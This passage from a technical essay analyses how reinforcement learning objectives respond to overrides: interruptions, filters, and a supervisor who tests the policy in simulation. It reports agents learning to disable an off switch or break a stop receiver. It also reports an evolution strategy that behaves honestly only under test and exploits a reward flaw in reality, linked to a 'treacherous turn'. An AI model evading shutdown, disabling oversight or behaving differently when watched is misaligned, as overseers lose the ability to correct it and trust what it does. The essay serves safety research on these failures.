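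Leike and colleagues came across a milder case. Rainbow normally uses n-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before turning to an estimate. With n = 3, the new estimate is

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ max_b Q(s₃, b)

where s₃ is the state after three steps. They found that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky with this setting, so they set n to 1 in their experiments. They describe the effect as partly on-policy behaviour. One can also read it directly from the formula. The rewards r₂ and r₃ depend on the second and third executed actions, and after a drink most of those are random moves. Only the last term assumes that the agent can do as it chooses. An engineer who turns on n-step returns to speed up learning may therefore make an indifferent agent responsive to overrides without intending to.

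A more reliable way to predict whether the modification influences the solution is to check the source of each action after the first that enters the new estimate. The modification has no influence if these actions maximize the estimated value or are drawn from the agent's own policy, but it does if they are actions that the environment executed.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes to define an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the way its actions influence the world changes. Using this definition, one could check the answer by changing the operator's habits, training the robot again, and seeing whether its policy differs. A robot trained by Q-learning should arrive at the same policy, but it would learn a new route if the engineer moved the drop-off point. It still adapts to the layout and the rewards, and the operator is the only influence on its movements that it does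 not adapt to.

Langlois and Everitt use causal diagrams to argue that an agent trained on either of these objectives has no incentive to defeat the modification. *Discovering Agents* casts doubt on some of this field's reasoning about incentives. It gives an example in which the same diagram fits two recommendation systems with different incentives, and it lists Langlois and Everitt's work among the applications affected. Propositions 2 and 3 do not depend on any diagram, though, because changing P_A cannot change the solution of equations that do not contain it.

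### A bandit that inverts the agent's choices

In general, as *Discovering Agents* notes about this model, it is suboptimal to ignore what one knows about the overrides. Langlois and Everitt include a small experiment in which the cost is easy to calculate. It is a bandit, the standard name for a problem with one state, in which the agent pulls one of several arms and the episode ends. The three arms pay 1, 0 and −1. The action-selection function favours whichever arms the policy avoids:

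P_A(a | π) = exp(−3π(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−3π(b)) over the three arms. An arm that the policy never chooses has weight exp(0) = 1. An arm that it always chooses has weight exp(−3), about 0.05.

There is no next state, so Q-learning only has to estimate the average reward when each arm is executed. The estimates converge to the correct values, 1, 0 and −1, and the greedy policy puts all its probability on the first arm. The weights are then 0.05, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.05. The environment executes the first arm with probability 0.05 / 2.05, about 0.024, and each of the others with probability about 0.488. The expected reward is 0.024 × 1 + 0.488 × 0 − 0.488 × 1, about −0.46. Langlois and Everitt report the same figure for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa.

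They also ran an evolution strategy, a form of direct search that tries whole policies and moves towards those that get more reward. It doesn't need to estimate the value of any single arm. The table compares several policies, using rewards calculated from the formula.

| Policy (first, second, third arm) | Probability of execution | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm (Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa) | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | −0.46 |
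| Each arm equally often | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| Always the third arm | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 (average found by direct search) | 0.65, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.58 |

Always choosing the worst arm does fairly well, but it leaves the second arm as likely as the first. Direct search found that putting about a third of the probability on the second arm helps, because the environment then avoids that arm too. The last row shows that a slightly better policy exists. Q-learning ends up doing worse than an agent that picks arms at random.

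A plain random override could not have this effect in a bandit. If the operator replaces the agent's choice with probability p, and p does not depend on the policy, the expected reward is (1 − p) times the policy's expected reward without overrides, plus a fixed amount from the substitute actions. The policy that maximises this is also the best one without an operator, so the agent loses no reward by ignoring the overrides. It can lose reward if the modification depends on the policy, as in the inverting bandit, or if its actions can lead to states where overrides are more frequent, as in the loading bay.

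In both cases the loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, if two arms give rewards of 1 and −1 and a rule always executes the arm the agent did not choose, an indifferent agent chooses the better arm and receives −1 on every pull, while an agent that chose the worse arm would receive 1. With rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, the difference is 2,000 per pull. Propositions 2 and 3 still hold, because neither proof depends on how much reward the agent receives.

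Training also gives the agent no sign that its actions are being modified. In the inverting bandit, executing the first arm always gives a reward of 1, and executing the third always gives −1. Once Q-learning's estimates have converged to the correct value for each arm, the learning errors are zero. They therefore don't reveal that the agent has no estimate of how often the arm it chooses is the one executed.

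An engineer can detect the problem by comparing the agent's highest value estimate in the starting state with the average return it obtains when exploration is switched off. In the bandit, the agent's estimate is 1 and it earns −0.46. In the loading bay, the estimate is 0.9 and the robot earns about 0.47. The operator's stops reduce this policy's return by 0.43, but a different policy could not recover all of that. Going round earns 0.81, so the robot loses 0.34 by ignoring the operator.

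## Objectives that take the modification into account

The loading-bay robot loses 0.34 in reward by ignoring the operator's stops. A training method that ranks whole policies by the reward they receive would recover that loss, because the stops reduce the reward of every policy that crosses the bay. Reward maximisation ranks policies this way, and the empirical policy value objective, which underlies ordinary Sarsa, partly does. Both can also give the robot an incentive to break the stop-signal receiver.

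### Maximising the return actually obtained

Reward maximisation asks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ), with every action drawn from P_A(a | π, s)

The rewards in this sum are the ones the agent receives, so every stop that prevents a delivery also lowers J. Langlois and Everitt define an optimal policy for a modified-action MDP as one that maximises J. It follows directly from this definition that a policy satisfies the reward maximisation objective if and only if it is optimal for (M, P_A) (their Proposition 1). The other two objectives gave policies that are optimal for M alone.

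Methods that optimize J directly are called black-box searches and include genetic algorithms and evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt's experiments used an evolution strategy, which is the direct search that did well in the inverting bandit. It represents a policy as a table with one number for each state and action, and a formula converts these numbers into probabilities. It compares slightly different tables only by their average return, without using information about which states the agent visited or which actions took effect.

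Black-box searches such as evolution strategies are hard to make indifferent to overrides because they learn only from total reward, which already includes the effect of every override. They have no term for the next action, which is the part of Sarsa's update that Safe Sarsa changes. Orseau and Armstrong wrote in 2016 that it was unclear whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

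Direct reward maximisation is relatively rare in reinforcement learning, because ignoring the structure of the environment usually makes the search for a good policy much harder. In one of Langlois and Everitt's environments, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data than the other learners. It is also a local search, so it can settle on a policy that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall. Proposition 1 describes the policy that such a method searches for, which a particular training run may not find.

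In the loading bay, the answer depends on how often the operator presses the button. If the operator stops the robot with probability p on each step that it begins in the bay, the true value v of being there satisfies v = (1 − p) + 0.9 p v. Going across from the entrance is therefore worth

0.9 v = 0.9 (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9 p)

Going round is worth 0.81 whatever the probability p that the operator stops the robot on a given step. Going across is worth the same when p is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If the operator stops the robot on 30% of steps, going across is worth 0.86, so a reward-maximising robot crosses. At 90%, going across is worth 0.47, so the robot goes round. A reward maximiser therefore takes the route where it can be stopped if the stops reduce its return by less than the detour would.

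Now suppose the robot can spend one step at the entrance breaking the receiver. It can then cross without being stopped, so delivery takes three steps in total, the same as the way round. Both plans are worth 0.81, so above p = 0.53 a reward maximiser has no preference between taking the harmless way round and disabling the operator's button. If a pallet makes the way round one step longer, that route is worth only 0.73 and the robot breaks the receiver.

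### Two ways to escape a modification

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two strategies by which an agent can reduce the effect of a modification. One is to steer towards states where the modification constrains the agent less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. They say a learning algorithm that prefers such policies has an adversarial state incentive. Breaking the receiver and taking the detour are both examples of this strategy, since they take the robot to states where the operator cannot stop it.

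An agent can also reduce the modification on the step it is about to take. It might choose actions that do not set off a filter, or have a policy network whose structure looks harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. This is an adversarial policy incentive. The inverting bandit has a single state, so a policy that puts most of its probability on the worst arm to get the best one executed can only be an example of this incentive.

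Influence diagrams make the definitions exact. An influence diagram is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows a direct influence. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities to be maximised, and the rest follow fixed probabilities. Here the decision is the policy Π, which stays the same throughout an episode, and the utilities are the rewards. At each step t, the state S_t and the executed action A_t influence the reward R_t and the next state.

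The action-selection function P_A is also a node, with an arrow to every executed action and another to Π. The arrow to Π is there even if the learner never observes P_A directly, because training with a different P_A produces different data and may produce a different policy. A training method therefore defines a mapping from P_A to policies.

An agent can have a reason to respond to P_A only if two separate paths lead from P_A to the same reward. The control path goes through Π, and the information path does not. Where the two paths meet determines which incentive is possible:

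- If they meet before the control path has reached a state, the diagram admits an adversarial policy incentive. The control path P_A → Π → A₀ → R₀ and the information path P_A → A₀ → R₀ meet at A₀, the action on the current step.
- If they meet at a state or later, the diagram admits an adversarial state incentive. The control path P_A → Π → A₀ → S₁ → A₁ → R₁ and the information path P_A → A₁ → R₁ meet at A₁, after the agent has influenced S₁.

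The diagram for reward maximisation contains both pairs. To "admit" an incentive means only that the diagram's structure allows it. A reward maximiser has no incentive to break the receiver when the operator stops the agent on 30% of steps, although the diagram is the same as when the operator stops it on 90%.

Each diagram represents the problem that the objective solves, which may differ from the process that generates the data. For example, the operator changes the actions of a robot trained by Q-learning, but the Bellman optimality equations solve a problem in which the operator is absent. Their diagram therefore has no arrow from P_A to the actions. Every path from P_A to a reward then goes through Π, and there is no information path for a control path to meet.

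| Objective | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical policy value | Yes | No |
| Virtual policy value | No | No |
| Bellman optimality | No | No |

### Valuing the next action as executed

The empirical policy value objective takes the policy-value equations and draws the next action from the executed distribution:

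Q_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( Q_π(s′, a′) ), with a′ drawn from P_A(a′ | π, s′)

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q_π(s, a)

Ordinary Sarsa pursues this objective when it updates the value of the executed action and uses the next executed action as a′. Langlois and Everitt call this version Empirical Sarsa, to distinguish it from Virtual Sarsa. It is the easiest version to implement because the log already contains both actions.

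The empirical policy π̇ is defined by π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s), so drawing a′ from P_A is the same as drawing it from π̇. For a fixed policy π, the first equation is therefore the ordinary policy-value equation for π̇ in the unmodified MDP M, and the values Q_π are the values of π̇ in M (Proposition 4). Q_π(s, a) correctly gives the agent's expected return if action a takes effect in s and the modifications continue afterwards.

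With the operator stopping the robot on 90% of steps in the bay, the objectives give these values:

| State and action | Bellman optimality, virtual policy value | Empirical policy value |
|---|---|---|
| In the bay, forward | 1 | 1 |
| In the bay, stop | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| At the entrance, across | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| At the entrance, round | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Under the empirical objective, the robot takes the detour. If the detour were one step longer and the robot could break the receiver, it would break it, as a reward maximiser would.

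The two differ in the second equation, under which the agent chooses the action that would have the highest value if executed, regardless of how likely that action is to be executed. An agent that satisfies both equations accounts for modifications on every later step but ignores the one on the current step.

Suppose a speed governor operates in one aisle of the warehouse. At a junction, the robot can enter the aisle for no immediate reward or end its run at a nearby shelf for a reward of 0.5. In the aisle, it takes one action, which ends the run: "fast" earns 2, "slow" earns 1 and "stop" earns 0. The governor changes "fast" to "stop" 90% of the time and never changes "slow", so choosing "fast" earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average.

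| Objective | At the junction | In the aisle | Return, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality, virtual policy value | Enter the aisle | Fast | 0.18 |
| Empirical policy value | Go to the shelf | Fast | 0.5 |
| Reward maximisation | Enter the aisle | Slow | 0.9 |

In the aisle, the agent with the empirical objective would choose "fast", because an executed "fast" is worth 2 and the agent's value for "fast" doesn't account for the governor's stops. Its value for entering the aisle correctly includes those stops, so at the junction entering is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The agent therefore stays out of the aisle, although it could have earned 0.9 by entering and driving slowly.

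The empirical objective gives no protection when the task has only one step and the modification happens on that step. In the inverting bandit, Langlois and Everitt's Empirical Sarsa put all its probability on the first arm and earned −0.46, the same as Q-learning.

The influence diagram for this objective shows the same pattern. The policy appears on both sides of the equations, in the values and in the choice based on them, so the objective is not a single optimisation problem and no single-decision diagram can represent it. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw only the first step and hold the policy for later steps fixed. In their diagram, P_A has an arrow to A₁ but none to A₀. This keeps the pair of paths that meets after S₁ and removes the pair that meets at A₀, so the diagram admits the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

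For plain interruptions, ignoring the current step costs nothing. If the operator replaces the robot's choice with probability p(s), and neither p(s) nor the substitute action depends on the policy, the expected value of being in a state is

(1 − p) × the value of the chosen action + p × the value of the substitute

The agent can influence only the first part, which the action with the highest value maximises. A policy that satisfies the empirical objective therefore also maximises the actual return. This explains why Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy both learned to disable the off switch and avoid the whisky in Langlois and Everitt's grids. In the original off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, the interruption comes half the time and lasts until the episode ends. Pressing the button first doubles the agent's chance of reaching the goal, which is worth a few extra steps under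 either objective.

The two objectives differ when the modification depends on what the agent intends, as the speed governor's does. Ordinary Sarsa will not train a robot to respect a filter and work well within it. The robot will keep attempting the forbidden move wherever the filter operates, and will avoid those places if it has somewhere better to go.

### Why Sarsa is not safely interruptible

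Orseau and Armstrong reuse their two-state example to prove that ordinary Sarsa fails their definition of safe interruptibility (Theorem 15). At the start, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in the same state, while action a gives 1 and leads to the second state. There, a gives 1 again and a forced b gives 0. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, a has a value of 2 at the start. Taking b once and a from then on has a value of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so a is better by 0.1.

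The proof has two parts, and the first finds the values that Sarsa learns when interruptions continue. Once exploration has faded, the next action is the interruption policy's with probability θ I(s′), and otherwise the greedy one. Sarsa's values therefore have to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( θ I(s′) Q(s′, π_INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_b Q(s′, b) )

where Q(s′, π_INT) is the average value of the actions that the interruption policy takes. This is the empirical policy value equation with an interruption as the modification.

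Orseau and Armstrong show in Lemma 16 that Sarsa's estimates move toward the solution. If any two tables of values whose entries differ by at most d are put into the right-hand side, the averages under the interruption policy differ by at most d, and so do the two maxima. A weighted average of these differences is also at most d, and multiplying it by γ reduces it to at most γd. Repeating the step brings any starting table ever closer to the same solution, apart from noise due to exploration, which dies away.

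The second part compares the two actions under that solution. To get exact numbers, we assume that both actions in the second state lead back to the start.

| Interruption probability θ | Value of a at the start | Value of b at the start | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | a |
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.83 | a |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.80 | b |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.80 | b |

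The choice between a and b changes at θ = 0.3. Always taking b is worth 1.8, and a matches this when the second state is worth 1.6, because 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8. In the second state, the agent gets 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9 if it isn't interrupted and 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 if it is. The average is 1.9 − θ, which equals 1.6 when θ is 0.3.

At θ = 0.5, the table's 1.70 is the value of taking a once and b afterwards. Taking a every time is worth slightly less, 1.67. The flip comes somewhat earlier if one of the two actions leaves the agent in the second state, at about 0.22 if that action is a and about 0.27 if it is b. Orseau and Armstrong do not need the exact point because their bound of 1.75 for θ of at least 0.5 holds wherever those actions lead.

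Safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1, so every permitted schedule eventually stays above 0.3. From then on, the values that Sarsa approaches favour b. If the interruptions stopped permanently, the learned policy would still fall 0.2 short of the optimum from the starting state, however long the training had lasted. The gap from the second state is 0.1, so the average gap over time cannot go to zero, and Sarsa fails both the weak and strong forms of the definition.

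Keeping θ below 0.3 would preserve the right choice in this example, but θ is the probability that the agent obeys a button press, so the agent would have to ignore more than 70% of presses. Even that would not be enough in a task where a is better than b by less than 0.1.

### An objective that no policy satisfies

The empirical objective's two equations may also have no solution, but only if the modification depends on the policy. Interruptions like Orseau and Armstrong's cannot cause this, since Lemma 16 guarantees a single table of values for any fixed θ.

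Langlois and Everitt's example has one state, three actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2 respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The modification applies only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability exactly 1, in which case the environment executes action 2 instead.

A policy that satisfies the objective must be greedy with respect to its own values. It can never choose action 2, because action 1 is always worth more. So it chooses action 3 with some probability α and action 1 with probability 1 − α, which leaves two cases.

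If α is below 1, nothing modifies the actions. Write q for the value of action 3. Then

q = 1 + 0.9 ( 2 (1 − α) + α q )

q = (2.8 − 1.8 α) / (1 − 0.9 α) = 2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9 α)

This is above 2 for every α, so action 3 is better than action 1. A greedy policy would then have to choose action 3 with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that α is below 1.

If α is exactly 1, the environment executes action 2 on the next step. Action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 and action 1 is still worth 2, so a greedy policy would choose action 1, which is again a contradiction. In their appendix, Langlois and Everitt give a different formula for q and appear to name the wrong action as the best one in the second case, but they correctly conclude that no policy satisfies both equations.

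This problem can stay hidden during training. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 settles on action 3. It chooses action 3 with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033, so the modification never applies. Action 3 is worth 6.25 under this policy, and the agent earns an average of 5.83 per episode. When the engineer then switches exploration off, the probability of action 3 becomes exactly 1 and the agent earns −2 in every episode.

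Reward maximisation has no best policy in the same environment, because the return rises towards 10 as α approaches 1 and then drops to −2 at α = 1. The sudden jump in P_A causes this drop. A search can still find policies with returns arbitrarily close to 10. If P_A changes smoothly with the policy, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the empirical objective has a solution, as long as the policy can divide its probability between actions of equal value.

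That solution may still be poor. If the environment instead swaps action 3 for action 2 with probability α, the only solution is to choose action 3 about 47% of the time, which makes action 3 worth exactly 2, the same as action 1. This policy earns about 1.11, less than the 2 earned by always choosing action 1. The best policy chooses action 3 about 9% of the time and earns 2.04. The agent with the empirical objective overuses action 3 because its objective leaves out the swap on the current step.

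A learner that always takes the single best action cannot maintain a 47% mixture. If it chooses action 3 every time, the swaps lower the value of action 3 to −0.8, and the learner changes to action 1. The swaps then stop, the value of action 3 rises to 2.8, and the learner changes back. Langlois and Everitt prove that Empirical Sarsa converges if there is a solution whose policy picks a single best action in each state, every action in every state keeps occurring, and the learner's policy approaches the greedy one (their Theorem 8). The first condition fails here because the only solution in this example is a mixture. An engineer who sees Sarsa alternate between the same two actions late in training should check whether the modification depends on the policy before lowering the learning rate.

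## When the supervisor inspects the whole policy

Some supervisors decide whether to intervene by looking at what the agent would do in a different situation. Suppose an engineer runs the warehouse robot's current policy in a simulated loading bay before each shift, and locks the real robot's motors if the simulated one drives through a barrier. Whether the real robot can go forward then depends on what its policy does in a situation the robot may not encounter that day.

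An ordinary MDP cannot represent this arrangement. It could represent an operator who turns "forward" into "stop" nine times in ten, by treating the floor as so slippery that "forward" has a 10% chance of working. But in the engineer's scheme, "forward" works for a robot with one policy and fails for a robot with another, although both are in the same state and chose the same action. Langlois and Everitt point out that a modification can be rewritten as a state transition only if it depends solely on the state and the action chosen there. A modified-action MDP also allows modifications that depend on the policy.

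### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment with a supervisor of this kind. In the starting state, Choice, the agent picks whether to do a task in simulation (the state Sim) or in reality (the state Real). It lands in the other state 10% of the time, which ensures that it sees both. In either state, it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function, and the episode then ends. It can also abort in any state, which ends the episode with a reward of −3.

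| State | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent enters Real, the supervisor simulates its policy in Sim. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the real agent's action with an abort. Writing x for π(Exploit | Sim), the probability that the policy exploits in simulation, the action-selection function in Real is

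P_A(a | π, Real) = (1 − x) π(a | Real) for Complete and Exploit

P_A(Abort | π, Real) = (1 − x) π(Abort | Real) + x

In the other states, the agent's choice takes effect unchanged. The supervisor does not check the agent's choice in Real, so an agent that would complete the task in Sim can take any action in Real.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for 10 million steps per run. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy, which chose one action in each state with a probability above 99%. The table compares these policies with the honest policy. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's rewards and the 10% chance of landing in the other state, leaving out exploration.

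| Algorithm | Choice | In Sim | In Real | Expected return | Episodes aborted | Episodes with an exploit in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 90% | 0% |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 0% | 90% |
| None (honest completion) | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |

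For Q-learning, the return is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. But it values an executed exploit at 3 in Real and 1 in Sim, so it estimates that choosing Real is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. It can learn the value for Real because it explores during training. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the training policy exploits in Sim about 93% of the time, so the supervisor still lets through about 7% of the visits to Real.

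All three value-based learners initially chose the honest actions, Real in Choice and Complete elsewhere. Every estimate started at zero, and the software broke ties in favour of the first action on its list, which happened to be the honest one. The learners earned close to 2 per episode at first, then learned worse policies. An engineer watching Q-learning's reward would have seen it fall from nearly 2 to nearly −3.

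Empirical Sarsa's estimate for entering Real includes the aborts, so it chooses Sim, for a return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. It could triple that return by completing the task in both places. It never learns to, because in Sim an executed exploit earns 1 and a completion earns 0. Exploiting in Sim leads to an abort in Real, but the abort comes in a different episode, so no update that follows the rewards from one step to the next connects the two.

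### Why the reward maximiser behaves well only in simulation

The evolution strategy compares whole policies by their average return, so it does pick up this connection. For an agent that chooses Real and exploits there, the expected return is

0.9 × (3 (1 − x) − 3x) + 0.1 × x = 2.7 − 5.3x

Exploiting in Sim gains at most 0.1, because the agent is in Sim only one time in ten. It loses up to 5.4, because the supervisor then aborts the other nine episodes. The best policy therefore has x = 0. In Real, the supervisor has already decided based only on x, so the agent has no reason to give up the extra reward for exploiting there.

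Occasional testing wouldn't help much. If the supervisor ran the simulation before only a fraction k of visits to Real, exploiting everywhere would earn 2.8 − 5.4k, which is less than 2.7 when k is above about 2%. Testing one visit in fifty is therefore enough to make the reward maximiser pass the test, but it wouldn't become honest however often the supervisor tested it.

The reward maximiser's policy depends on telling Sim from Real. Suppose the two looked identical, so that the agent had to exploit with the same probability x in both. The return from choosing Real would be 0.9 × (2 − 4x − x²) + 0.1x, which peaks at 1.8 when x = 0. Choosing Sim would earn at most 0.6. The agent would then complete the task honestly, even though the flawed reward and the supervisor were the same. A language model that can tell a test from real use raises the same difficulty.

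Langlois and Everitt describe the evolution strategy's policy as a kind of "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well while it is weak or watched and changes its behavior later. They say the agent intentionally does worse in some situations to fool the supervisor. The effect is the same, but "intentionally" is too strong, because the policy is a table of nine numbers and nothing in it represents a supervisor. The search kept the numbers that produced more reward, and those happened to pass the test. The adversarial policy incentive can produce this behavior without any planning or understanding on the agent's part.

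None of the 100 runs got stuck at Empirical Sarsa's policy, though a local search might have. From that policy, choosing Real slightly more often lowers the return, and so does exploiting slightly less in Sim.

### Is it better for the agent to fail visibly?

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are "arguably the most preferable agents" here, even though they earn the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. An engineer who sees nine in ten episodes end in an abort will look for the cause. Once the engineer makes exploiting worth less than completing in both states, Q-learning will learn the honest policy and earn 1.8. The evolution strategy's log contains no aborts, and its return of 2.7 is suspicious only to someone who knows that honest work cannot earn more than 1.8. In a realistic task, perhaps nobody knows that limit.

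The argument relies on Langlois and Everitt's assumption that the simulation has the same flaw as reality. Suppose exploiting earned −1 in Sim and still earned 3 in Real, perhaps because the simulator's designers had fixed a bug that the real system still had. Q-learning would complete the task in Sim, pass every test, and exploit in Real. Its policy and return would be exactly the same as the evolution strategy's, even though it had no incentive to deceive. An indifferent algorithm will therefore fail visibly only if the simulator makes that failure possible.

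It also relies on the supervisor catching the agent every time, because Q-learning tries to exploit in reality on every visit and only the supervisor prevents it. If the supervisor tested half of the visits, Q-learning would exploit in reality in 45% of episodes, causing real damage. This may still be better than the evolution strategy's 90%, and the aborts would still reveal its attempts.

Failed episodes are harmless in a toy environment but could be harmful elsewhere. At two steps each, 10 million steps make about 5 million episodes, and the supervisor aborted roughly four in five episodes after Q-learning had settled. If an abort meant an emergency stop on a motorway, a handful might be too many. The failures also came after a period of good behaviour, so a supervisor who relaxed after the first few thousand episodes could miss them. Someone also has to respond to the failures by fixing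 the reward, and an engineer who instead trained all four agents and kept the one with the highest return would keep the one that deceives the supervisor.

Empirical Sarsa also does well by the standard of visibility. It exploits openly in simulation, where this does no harm, and the supervisor aborts only 10% of its episodes, so it exposes the same flaw with a ninth of the failures. Its disadvantage showed in the off-switch grid, where it learned to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt's preference for the indifferent agents is most convincing during development, when aborts do little harm and people are looking for mistakes in the reward, and much less so for a system already in use. *MAMDP Experiments*, by Langlois, contains the code for these runs, so it would be easy to vary the rewards and see how often the preference holds.

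### When the environment responds to the policy

Other people besides a supervisor can react to an agent's general habits. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. If a car switches at random between careful and aggressive days, other drivers treat it the same every day, and careful driving will probably look better. But if every car of that type is known to be careful, other drivers start cutting in front of it, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

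A Newcomblike decision process is an MDP in which the transitions and rewards depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. The agent's chosen action takes effect, but its result depends on the policy. In a modified-action MDP, the policy affects which action takes effect, but that action then has the same average result for every policy. For example, an executed exploit in Real always earns 3. A Q-learner in a modified-action MDP is therefore estimating fixed numbers, whereas in a Newcomblike process the numbers it estimates change as it learns.

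The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. Bell and colleagues use a version with smaller rewards. If p is the probability that the policy takes only the closed box, then doing so earns 10p on average and taking both earns 5 + 10p. For any given policy, taking both therefore earns 5 more. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes only the closed box and earns 10.

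A value-based learner compares the two actions under its current policy, finds that taking both is better, and ends up with 5. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that policy. They prove that if a learner becomes greedy over time and its values are accurate in the limit, any policy it converges to is ratifiable (Theorem 2). The result covers tabular Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, provided that they keep exploring, their learning rates are suitable and the environment changes continuously with the policy.

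The theorem also helps explain Simulation-Oversight. Described in terms of the agent's intended actions, that environment would be a Newcomblike process, because an intended exploit in Real earns 3 or −3 depending on the policy. The evolution strategy's policy isn't ratifiable there, because in Sim it completes the task for 0 when exploiting would earn 1. A value-based learner could not settle on that policy, but it could settle on one like Empirical Sarsa's, which has a return of 0.6.

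### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike process has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, another of the examples, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city he predicts from the agent's policy. The agent receives a reward of 10 if it survives. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also optimal. An ε-greedy agent cannot converge to this policy because it always favours one city, and as soon as it does, the other looks better. If it alternated evenly, its choices would match the optimal split overall, but it would earn almost nothing because its policy at any given time would be nearly deterministic, so Death could predict its choice.

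A softmax agent does better in some of these problems. It can mix actions because it gives each one a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where the temperature β falls over time. In an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, the softmax agents reliably found the best mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture and learning pushes the agent away from it. They prove that the softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in this problem (Theorem 6).

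Bell and colleagues also tested a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does, a win earns 1 and a loss earns −10. Always playing rock would draw every game and earn 0, the most any policy can earn. But against an opponent who always plays rock, paper would earn 1, so the learner switches to paper, then to scissors, and so on. In five runs, an ε-greedy agent kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. The researchers believe that even the long-run frequencies of the moves never settle, but they have not proved it.

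### Finding the best policy anyway

Research on performative reinforcement learning addresses similar questions about deployed systems. Its standard goal is a stable policy, meaning one that is optimal in the environment it brings about. Taking both boxes is stable in this sense. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, examines what stability a learner can achieve without assuming that small changes in the policy have small effects. A learner can always approach a local form of stability by drawing a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. This local form weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. But in one of Mandal's examples, every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount. A learner that appears stable in the states it visits may still have a much better alternative in other states.

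Stability is also a modest goal, as Newcomb's problem shows. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents a method that aims for the best policy instead. The method makes small changes to the policy, measures how the return changes, and moves the policy in the direction that increases the return. Chen and Huang prove that it gets close to the best policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, every policy visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomness in the policy is large enough to outweigh the environment's response.

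In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) also evaluate whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 1 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing, so taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. Their agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy they tested. But they gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the result doesn't show that an agent could discover the predictor from experience.

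Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) go further in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* and argue that an agent needs self-reflection to do well on average across many environments that simulate it. The evolution strategy succeeded in Simulation-Oversight without self-reflection, but that was a single environment, and it had millions of steps to find the right nine numbers.

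Methods that evaluate whole policies would help the self-driving car account for how people respond to careful driving, as its designers want. But a supervisor's test also responds to the policy. If the reward is flawed, a method that solves Newcomb's problem by comparing the returns of whole policies has the same incentive as the evolution strategy to learn a policy that passes the test in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

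## Recording the intended or the executed action

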